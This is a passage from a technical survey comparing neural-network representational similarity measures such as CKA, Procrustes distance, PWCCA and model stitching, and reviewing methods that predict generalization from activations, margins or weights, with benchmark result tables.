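With this scaling, Procrustes distance has the same invariances as CKA, but it gives less weight to the directions with the largest spread. Ding and colleagues explain this with two layers that have the same principal components but different spreads along them. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the spreads along the ith component, the squared Procrustes distance d² is the sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ)². The canonical correlation distance is zero, while the largest components dominate CKA.

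CKA and Procrustes distance differ greatly when we delete a layer's small components and compare the result with the original. Suppose a layer has 768 components with variances in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and we keep only the first 23. This removes almost half the variance, but CKA is still 0.99. The squared Procrustes distance, d², depends on the share of variance that remains, and is 0.56.

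### Deleting directions and changing seeds

Ding and colleagues ran this test on the last layer of BERT, deleting its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining activations. They counted the change as detectable by a given measure once the distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer of a BERT trained from another random seed.

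| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It had lost more than half of this advantage by the time CKA detected the change.

PWCCA did best here but worst on specificity. It placed the seventh layer of one BERT farther from the seventh layer of another BERT than from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers three steps away. Under Procrustes distance, this held only for layers four or five steps away.

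The specificity test assumes that a change of seed makes no important difference, which isn't always true. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced both tests with a single procedure. They took a collection of networks or layers, chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference, and ranked the others by how far their accuracy fell short of it. They then checked how well this ranking matched a ranking by distance from the reference. These are the rank correlations for some of their collections:

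| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth of layer (BERT) | Matching questions to answers, with a probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components (BERT) | Film reviews, with a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
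| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed (ResNet-14) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The most interesting result comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer. The 100 networks had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences only, so activations on familiar inputs carried some information about failures on unfamiliar ones. PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed was therefore partly a response to real differences between the networks, though it had seemed to be a fault.

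In the last three rows the correlations are weak for every measure, and Ding and colleagues offer these collections as a challenge for future work. They recommend Procrustes distance because it was usually close to the best, but its lead is small. Its average over the language tests was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the inputs, and the procedure does not distinguish between these cases.

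### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on a much larger collection, with 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with the networks' predictions, one using differences in accuracy and the other using differences in output for each input.

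The other four tests rely on how the researchers trained or chose the networks. Three of them each use groups of networks that differ in one respect, either how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue in the input indicated the label, or how much the researchers altered the training data. A measure passes these tests if it gives higher similarity scores within a group than between groups. To pass the sixth test, it should give lower similarity scores to layers of one network the farther apart they are.

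The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and then for ResNet18 on photographs. Jaccard similarity is the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks, calculated as in Cain's experiment.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.14, 0.21 | −0.33, −0.02 | 0.17, −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.24 | −0.32, 0.13 | 0.54, 0.36 |
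| Random labels | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.39, 0.79 |
| Layer distance | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.96, 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last give rank correlations. The others give the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair within a group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Guessing would give about 0.2 with four groups of five networks.

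No measure was best for all types of data. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. The scaling step also matters, since a version of Procrustes distance that skips it scored 0.86 instead of 0.49 at detecting random labels in BERT.

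The accuracy results are the least reliable. They come from ten networks that differ only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs, and the pairs aren't independent because each network appears in nine of them. With 24 measures and many datasets, some correlations of about 0.3 will appear by chance. The tests based on training are clearer, but they rely on the assumption that networks trained differently also work differently inside. Klabunde and colleagues checked this assumption using the networks' performance, but acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns.

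*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, May 2026) reports the latest scores and compares several layers at once. Khandait and Gerken turn each layer's table of similarities between inputs into the step probabilities of a random walk, then multiply the tables of different layers. Two inputs count as similar if the walk through the layers is likely to lead from one to the other. They compare the resulting tables using CKA or distance correlation, a related measure based on distances. They also tried raising a single layer's table to a power.

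| Networks | Behaviour | Best of the 24 earlier measures | Best of the four new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2 | Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BERT | Output | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM2 | Output | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ResNet101 | Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG11 | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG19 | Accuracy | 0.11 | 0.19 |

On Ding and colleagues' challenge set, the multi-layer version of CKA raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. (The paper's table seems to swap the labels of its two kinds of rank correlation, and these are the figures that match the earlier ones.)

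The best new measure and the best choice of layers both vary from row to row, though it is plausible that several layers would predict behaviour better than one. For language models, layers spread through the network worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for output. Someone with a new pair of networks wouldn't know which version to use. Results on graphs were mixed, and Khandait and Gerken note that multiplying too many tables makes them all look alike.

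### Stitching two networks together

Another way to connect activations with behaviour is to make one network work from the other's activations. Csiszárik and colleagues did this when they joined the front of one image network to the back of another through a trained layer, a technique known as stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a measure:

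stitching penalty = lowest error of the stitched network − error of the network that supplies the back.

The lowest error is the error of the best connecting layer of a chosen simple type. In the toy pair, a layer that computes 1 − h2 and 1 − h1 gives network B exactly its normal activations, so the penalty is zero.

The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network as the front, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they retrained the whole back instead, an untrained front could do as well as a trained one. In their survey of similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues note that stitching takes more computation than a formula, and that random variation in training the connecting layer makes the result less stable.

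Bansal and colleagues found that stitching and CKA often give conflicting results. Networks that differed only in their starting weights could be stitched with a penalty of at most 3 percentage points, although the CKA between them varied widely and could be 0. Stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them gave a penalty of at most 5 points, while their CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

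"Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations" argues that stitching gives the better answer, because CKA also counts activity that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has 64 uncorrelated neurons, and we add 1,000 neurons of random noise with the same variance. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is about 0.25 even with unlimited inputs, but the connecting layer used in stitching can give the noise zero weight. Stitching can also show which of two layers is better. When the early layers of a network trained on more data were stitched to the later layers of another network, they lowered that network's error, so the stitching penalty was negative. CKA could show only that the two layers differed.

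In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues measured CKA while they trained a connecting layer. They started from the linear map that best reproduced the second network's usual activations, then trained it on the task. The stitched network's performance improved while the CKA between the supplied activations and the usual ones fell. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the connecting layer to lower CKA without losing accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, but CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 when they stitched different ResNets together. They conclude that similarity scores are "not necessarily indicative of task performance on a stitched network".

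Stitching can be too lenient, however. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy even when the front ended at a much later layer than the one it replaced. They suspect that because a late layer already separates the classes, the connecting layer only needs to produce some pattern that the back classifies correctly. Balogh and Jelasity's finding that stitched activations differ from the usual ones supports this explanation.

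One safeguard is to stitch in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that success in one direction shows only that the first layer has all the task information in the second, which may have less. They also prove that two layers with exactly the same information about the input must have the same information about any task determined by that input, while the reverse doesn't hold. This result requires identical information, which a CKA of 0.95 doesn't establish, so it doesn't guarantee that similar activations support similar behaviour.

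### The same function with different activations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how far activations and function can vary independently in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Its hidden activations are W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. The researchers derived every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible, including those not related by the invertible maps described earlier, and found that the hidden activations could take almost any form. In one solution, the activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant. Changing only W₂, by contrast, alters the function without changing the hidden activations.

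Yet trained networks often resemble one another. Braun and colleagues' explanation is that solutions with the smallest possible weights all have the same similarity table, which reflects the structure of the task. The need to cope with noise in its own weights forces a network towards this table, but the need to cope with noisy inputs or to do well on new data doesn't.

A single hidden neuron shows why. Its output is the same whether its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 or are 10 and 0.1. But small random errors in the weights produce an output variance proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so balanced weights tolerate such errors much better. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations of nonlinear ones gave similar results. If this explanation is right, a high similarity score may partly reflect a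 shared way of tolerating errors as well as a shared function.

### Similar activations, different predictions

Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks are a practical example of the opposite case. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it, and training on such images makes a network more robust. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks become very similar whatever their design. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, October 2025) tested whether the networks' predictions become similar too.

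Similar activations did not mean similar behaviour on ImageNet. As the networks became more robust, their activations in the last hidden layer became more similar by four measures, including CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard, but the networks agreed less often about what an image showed. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, only Jaccard similarity rose significantly with robustness.

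One possible explanation was that the networks had different activations only for the images on which they disagreed. To test this, Klabunde and colleagues computed similarity separately for the images on which the networks agreed and those on which they disagreed. By three of the measures, activations were more similar for the images with disagreement. By Jaccard similarity they were slightly less similar, a difference of less than one neighbour in ten. The researchers can't explain why similarity would be higher when the networks disagree. Small-sample bias may have contributed if there were fewer images with disagreement, but it wouldn't explain why similarity was so close in the two groups.

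The disagreement seems to come from the final classifying layer. When the researchers replaced it with a newly trained linear layer, the networks agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks did, although the new layers were less accurate. So the activations could support more uniform predictions, but the original classifiers had used them differently. A score for the last hidden layer doesn't measure this difference, because the classifier comes after that layer.

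### Telling families and algorithms apart

A measure can also be useful for telling different kinds of network apart, even if they perform equally well. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a study they first posted in September 2025, compared 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet. They grouped the models into families by design and training method, and calculated

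d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / √(average of the two variances).

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the methods that map one layer onto the other, those that allow more kinds of map separate the families less well. Wu and colleagues suggest that a linear map may be able to extract much the same information in all families, even though that information is arranged differently. If so, the low scores at the bottom of the table correctly reflect what the families share. A high d′ shows that a measure picks up traces of design and training that needn't affect behaviour.

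Combining the measures with similarity network fusion raised d′ to 12.42. This method links each model to its nearest neighbours under each measure and strengthens links that appear under several measures. It sharpens clusters by design, which may explain part of the gain. Applying the same steps to one measure alone would be a useful control.

Networks with the same behaviour can also use different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) looked for a way to detect this. They built transformers that use one of six algorithms to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

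A single similarity score between two networks has no obvious threshold, so Sun and Toneva compare it with the variation among networks that use the same algorithm. In each trial, they check whether a network is closer to another version of itself than to the network under comparison. The resulting score is 1 if both outcomes are equally common and 0 if the network's own version is always closer.

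The method gave high scores to networks that used the same algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Behaviour alone couldn't have revealed these differences. When language models had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the families solve the task differently. However, Sun and Toneva made new versions of a language model by altering parts that earlier studies had identified as irrelevant to the task, so the method needs some prior knowledge of the mechanism.

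### Different measures for different questions

In The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams argues that these disagreements aren't failures, because predictive and geometric measures "answer different questions". Predictive measures test whether one system's activity contains the information needed to reconstruct another's, while geometric measures test whether the two systems organise that information in the same way. Williams recommends reporting several measures and warns against ranking models by a single score.

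Almudévar and Ortega make this reply more exact by defining similarity relative to whatever uses the activations. Two layers can be different if the component that uses them can only rotate their activations, but identical if it can apply any linear map. Network C's change from s and 10r to 10s and r is an example. Canonical correlation shows no difference, which is correct if the next layer can adapt to the change, while CKA shows a large difference, which is correct if it can't.

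The reply is reasonable, but some scores are still uninformative. In Ding and colleagues' sensitivity test, CKA measured the geometry correctly but missed most of the loss in probe accuracy, so it was the wrong tool for studying that loss. Reporting several measures helps only if the researcher has said beforehand which difference matters. The simplest way to check whether two networks make the same predictions is to run both on the same inputs and count the disagreements.

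## Can activation comparisons predict generalization?

Researchers usually estimate how accurate a network will be on new data by testing it on labelled examples set aside from training. Morcos and colleagues suggested in 2018 that comparing activations could make these examples unnecessary, because networks whose activations were more similar from one training run to the next were also more accurate on new images. Other researchers have looked for signs of generalization in a single network's activations or weights.

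### Memorising and generalising

Morcos and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, five with the correct labels and five with one shared set of random labels, which they could only memorise. All ten reached a training loss close to zero. The researchers then used PWCCA on the training images to compare each layer between pairs of networks.

Near the input, all pairs of networks were about equally similar, presumably because any image network needs to detect edges. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. Although the memorising networks had all learned the same labels, they were no more similar to one another than to the generalising ones. Morcos and colleagues conclude that each of them memorised the training data differently.

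The memorising networks' outputs agreed almost perfectly on the training images because the networks had learned the same labels. On test images, only the generalising networks had similar outputs. Close agreement on training images therefore does not show that networks have learned to generalise.

The results of the random-label test in the ReSi benchmark are only partly consistent with this. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of ResNet18s with different shares of random labels. By CKA, even the networks trained with the most random labels were more similar to one another than to networks in the other groups.

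The difference in the later layers may arise because a network that generalises can group images by class well before its last layer. Two networks that form the same ten groups will have similar activations. A network that memorises has to separate images that look alike, and may do so only at the very end. If so, the similarity scores partly reflect how tightly each network's classes cluster, which we can measure without training a second network.

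### A correlation of −0.96

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard number of filters in each layer to seven times that number (128 to 3,584 filters in the last convolutional layer). Wider networks were more similar to one another and more accurate on test images, and the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96. The researchers computed the distances from training images alone, so they proposed that the distances might predict test performance without a validation set.

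A layer's width affects how similar it looks to another layer by chance, so they compared a random sample of 128 filters from the last layer of every network. They argue that any remaining bias would make the wide networks look less similar, because the sample leaves out more of their filters.

Even when filters are sampled, however, width can still affect both distance and accuracy. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn against drawing conclusions from experiments that vary only one or two training settings, such as width. The setting may change both the measure and generalization, making them correlate without any direct link. For example, if distance had a correlation of −0.98 with width, accuracy had one of 0.98, and the two were related only through width, their correlation would be −0.98 × 0.98 = −0.96. The number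 of filters would then predict accuracy slightly better than comparing activations would, without the need to train a second network.

Kornblith and colleagues independently confirmed part of this explanation, using CKA to show that wider networks learn more similar representations. The link between width and generalization is less dependable. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 with three choices for each of seven settings. When only the width differed, its rank correlation with generalization was 0.17. A similarity score that mainly detects width would therefore have predicted generalization poorly for those networks.

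A better test would keep the width fixed, vary something else, such as the learning rate, and check whether the groups with the most similar copies are the most accurate. ReSi's accuracy test, which Khandait and Gerken still used in 2026, keeps the design fixed but measures whether similar networks have similar accuracies, so two equally bad networks could pass it. The mostly weak correlations in that test therefore neither support the 2018 proposal nor directly refute it.

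Even if activation comparisons can predict generalization, using them to avoid a validation set takes a lot of compute, because it requires training at least one more copy of the network. Holding out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would be enough to estimate the accuracy of a 90% accurate network with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

Networks can also be similar because they have all learned the same easy feature. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used RSA to compare models trained on artificial images. Two models were much more similar when an easy feature strongly predicted the label. Two models trained on the most difficult task, recognising textures, had a similarity of 0.41, lower than pairs trained on the other tasks. If an easy feature predicts the label only in the training data, networks that rely on it could be very similar and all fail on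 new data.

### Margins in the hidden layers

A margin is the distance from a training example to the nearest point where the network would change its answer. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* measures it in several layers of one network, using the activations as coordinates. Finding the exact nearest point in a deep network is infeasible, so the method uses a linear approximation:

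margin ≈ (f₁ − f₂) / ‖∇f₁ − ∇f₂‖,

where f₁ is the network's score for the correct class and f₂ is its highest score for any other class. The gradients (∇) show how quickly each score changes as the layer's activations change. The method leaves out training examples that the network misclassifies.

Multiplying a layer's activations by a constant above 1 and dividing the next weights by it would increase every margin without changing the network's output. To prevent this, the method divides the margins by the square root of the layer's total variance. In toy network A, suppose that h1 − h2 is the lead of the correct class over its rival. Input 1, at (1,0), is 0.71 from the line where the lead is zero. Dividing by 2/3, the square root of the total variance, gives a normalised margin of 1.06. Doubling both neurons and halving their output weights leaves it at 1.06, but doubling only h1 and halving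 its output weight lowers it to 0.85. Like CKA, normalised margins can therefore change when individual neurons in a ReLU network are rescaled, even though the output stays the same.

The researchers summarised the margins at the input and at each of three hidden layers with five statistics, such as the median and quartiles. They took logarithms of these 20 numbers and fitted a linear regression to predict the generalization gap from them. They then tested the regression on networks they had left out of the fit. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the gap that the predictions explain.

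| Statistics used | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All 20, without normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

These are strong results, but the networks were unusually easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy ranged from 12% to 73% and the generalization gap from 1 to 75 percentage points. Some of the small gaps came from heavy weight penalties, which lowered training accuracy. A predictor can do well on such a collection by detecting networks that failed to learn. Jiang and colleagues (2019) make a similar criticism and add that the networks all had the same depth.

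Another problem, noted in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020), is that the random split could put copies of the same network in both the fit and the test. The collection included two or three copies of each network that differed only in their random seed. With three copies and 10% of the networks held out, about 99% of the test networks would have had a copy in the fit. The variance of the generalization gap among copies was about a hundredth of its overall variance, so matching each test network to its copy would be enough for an R² of about 0.99. A linear regression on 20 numbers can't match every network to its copy, but the published figures may still be too high.

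### Forty measures compared

The 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues tested 40 measures under stricter conditions. They trained their networks until the training loss fell to about 0.01, so a measure couldn't score well just by reflecting which networks had failed to fit the data. They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalization gap, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the two rankings agree on the order of every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

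They also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. This exposes measures that reflect only one setting. A hypothetical measure that ranked networks by depth and broke ties at random would have an overall τ of 0.36, but only 0.11 in the controlled comparison.

| Measure | Overall τ | One setting varied at a time |
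|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from the largest singular values of the weights | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Sharpness measures how easily changes to the weights raise the error on the training data. It was among the best predictors, and in the controlled comparison it did slightly better than the true generalisation gap with noise of 2 percentage points added. The bound from singular values was misleading, because networks with a higher bound tended to generalise better.

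The output margin did poorly overall because it predicted the effects of some settings correctly and others incorrectly. Its τ was 0.76 when only depth varied, but −0.59 when only dropout (switching off random neurons during training) varied. This is a reason for caution about margins, but it doesn't rule out hidden-layer margins, because the study measured margins only at the output.

### The 2020 competition

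*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that gave hidden-layer measures a fairer test. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was meant to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. The program had about five minutes per network and no access to test data. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so ranking them by gap was essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

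The organisers scored each program in four steps:

1. For every pair of networks, record which one the program ranks higher and which one has the larger gap.
2. Within groups of networks that share certain settings, such as depth or learning rate, calculate how much the first record reveals about the second (their mutual information).
3. Divide by the uncertainty about which gap is larger, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
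4. Repeat for different choices of shared settings and keep the lowest result.

The last step penalises programs that merely detect a training setting. For example, a program that only detects depth would score zero, because it cannot distinguish between networks of equal depth.

One weakness of the scoring rule is that mutual information ignores direction. A program that orders every pair of networks wrongly scores as well as one that orders every pair correctly, and the direction can change from group to group. A high score therefore shows that a measure carries information about generalization, but someone applying it to a new collection of networks might not know which end of the ranking generalizes better.

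Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. It multiplied two numbers, one of which was the Davies–Bouldin index of how tightly a layer's activations cluster by class. Let Sᵢ be the typical distance of class i's activations from their mean, and let Mᵢⱼ be the distance between the means of classes i and j. The index is the average over all classes i of

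the largest value of (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ for any other class j.

For example, two classes with a spread of 1 each and means 4 apart have an index of 0.5. The index is lower when classes are tighter or more widely separated, and multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change it. Natekar and Sharma found that averaging over the other classes usually worked better than taking the largest value.

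The other number came from the network's predictions rather than its hidden activations. The program averaged pairs of training images with the same label, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network misclassified the blends. A network that has memorised wrong labels should misclassify many blends, because some of the paired images don't belong to the same class.

The table compares the winning entry's scores on the four final tasks with those of two margin measures from the same team. One measure used blended images, and the other used images with changes such as a different contrast. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

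| Training images | Clustering × blending | Margins, blended images | Margins, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 44.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Cats and dogs | 12.6 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.9 | 20.8 | 15.3 |

The winner's average score was 22.9. If each network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, and the program's ranking is in the right direction, a score of 44 corresponds to ordering about 87% of pairs correctly, and a score of 9 to about 68%. These accuracies are clearly better than guessing, but too low for choosing reliably between two networks.

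It is also hard to tell how much the clustering contributed. On a practice task with photographs of house numbers, the index scored 8.0 alone, the blending test 22.8 and their product 32.1. On a CIFAR-10 practice task, the product scored zero, although it reached 25.9 on the final CIFAR-10 task. The index's score also depended on the layer, rising from 1.8 in the first layer to 25.2 in the third layer from the end on the CIFAR-10 practice task. Natekar and Sharma chose the later layer using their knowledge of those networks, and recommend the first layer when the designs are unknown.

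Sharpness, which did well in 2019, scored only 1.8 and 15.9 on the two practice tasks. A measure's success on one collection of networks evidently predicts its success on another poorly.

Another entry measured how complicated a boundary between the classes has to be. Rajagopal, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Local Measures of Distortion*, fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to a layer's activations and counted the examples it needed to define the boundary. This count explained 59% and 81% of the variation in test accuracy on the two practice tasks when computed from training images, and 93% and 98% when computed from test images. However, as with Jia and colleagues' hull gap, someone with labelled test images could measure the accuracy directly.

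### Margins re-examined

The organisers released the competition's networks, and researchers have since used them as a benchmark. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), for example, scores networks by how they respond to disturbances in different layers. Another follow-up measured accuracy on artificial images in place of the missing test set. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) describes this accuracy as very predictive, but objects that the method doesn't link generalization to any property of the network.

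Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, used the same benchmark to examine when margins predict generalisation. In many cases a large margin did not correlate strongly with accuracy on new data. Wrong labels and noisy images in the training data also affected a network's margins very differently, so two networks could have different margins for reasons unrelated to how well they generalised.

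Mouton's remedy, called "constrained margins", is to measure the distance to the decision boundary only along the principal components of the data, the directions in which the data vary most. This restriction matters because a tiny change to the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 photograph can alter the network's answer even if no real photograph varies in that way. Constrained margins were generally more predictive of generalization than all the other margin measures, and they also outperformed other recent measures on the benchmark.

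This improvement came from measuring distances between images, not between hidden activations. Ordinary hidden margins predict better than ordinary input margins, and Mouton leaves the reason open. The evidence covers only small images and networks of 2 to 12 layers, because larger designs such as ResNets would have taken too much computation.

### Prediction from weights alone

Margins and clustering both require running the training data through the network. Unterthiner and colleagues tried to predict a network's accuracy without any data, by learning from other networks. They trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks with the same design but widely varying settings, roughly 30,000 on each of four image datasets. They described each network with 56 numbers, such as the mean, variance and quartiles of the weights in each layer. They then trained gradient-boosted decision trees,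 a standard prediction method, to predict test accuracy from these numbers, using half of the networks for each dataset for training and the other half for testing.

The predictions explained 98% to 99% of the variation in accuracy. Predictions made from the training settings, without the weights, explained 92% to 94%. The weights therefore carry extra information, though much of the variation was predictable from the settings alone.

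Predicting accuracy from a network's weights is different from predicting generalization. The networks Unterthiner and colleagues studied had only 4,970 weights each and didn't overfit, so their training and test accuracies were almost the same. Many did no better than guessing. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two popular optimisers, the largest bias in the final layer was alone enough to perfectly separate the networks that failed to train from those that succeeded. A high R² on such a collection shows that one can tell from the weights whether training worked, but Unterthiner and colleagues doubt that this will directly explain generalization.

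The predictor worked less well on unfamiliar networks. When it was fitted to networks trained on one dataset and used to rank networks trained on another, Kendall's τ was between 0.60 and 0.80. On the CIFAR-10 ResNets from the 2018 margin study, which were large enough to overfit, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for three widths. Ranking the same ResNets by training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, aimed to learn a better description of networks than hand-picked statistics. They present this as an alternative to comparing activations, which depends on the choice of data and, for similarity measures, is limited to two networks at a time. They trained a transformer to compress a network's weights into a short list of numbers from which a second transformer could reconstruct the weights. They also showed the first transformer the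 same network with its neurons in different orders, which helped because reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes.

A linear model then predicted each network's properties from the compressed description. On Unterthiner and colleagues' four collections, it explained 91% to 96% of the variation in test accuracy, but only 27% to 49% of the variation in the generalization gap. These figures include networks at earlier stages of training, so they aren't directly comparable with the 98% above. The low figures for the gap are unsurprising because the networks hardly overfit and their gaps were small. When the method ranked the gaps of networks trained on a different dataset, τ ranged from −0.04 to 0.39.

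The two teams disagree about how to build a fair collection. Unterthiner and colleagues used one network per combination of settings to avoid the near-duplicates they had noticed in the margin study. Schürholt and colleagues found that using the same seed for every network also creates shortcuts, because networks that start from the same weights stay recognisable after training. Prediction became harder when the seeds varied too. A later thesis, also called *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, 2024), extended the approach to ResNet-18s and to collections with different sizes, designs and tasks.

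### What each method needs

The methods avoid a validation set in different ways, and each has its own costs.

| Method | Data to assess a new network | Other trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between copies | Training inputs, without labels | At least one more copy, and groups with known accuracy to turn distances into predictions |
| Hidden-layer margins with regression | Labelled training data | A few hundred with known gaps |
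| Clustering and blending | Labelled training data | None, but it gives only a ranking |
| Weight statistics or hyper-representations | None | Thousands with known accuracy |
| Validation set | Labelled examples kept out of training | None |

For someone training their own network, a validation set is usually the easiest and most accurate option. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that held-out data would be a very strong baseline, and say that their main aim is to understand training. The alternatives are more attractive when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside, or when someone has downloaded a network without its training data. In the second case, only the weight-based methods work. Their accuracy depends on how closely the new network resembles those in the collection, and the prediction can't be checked directly without data.
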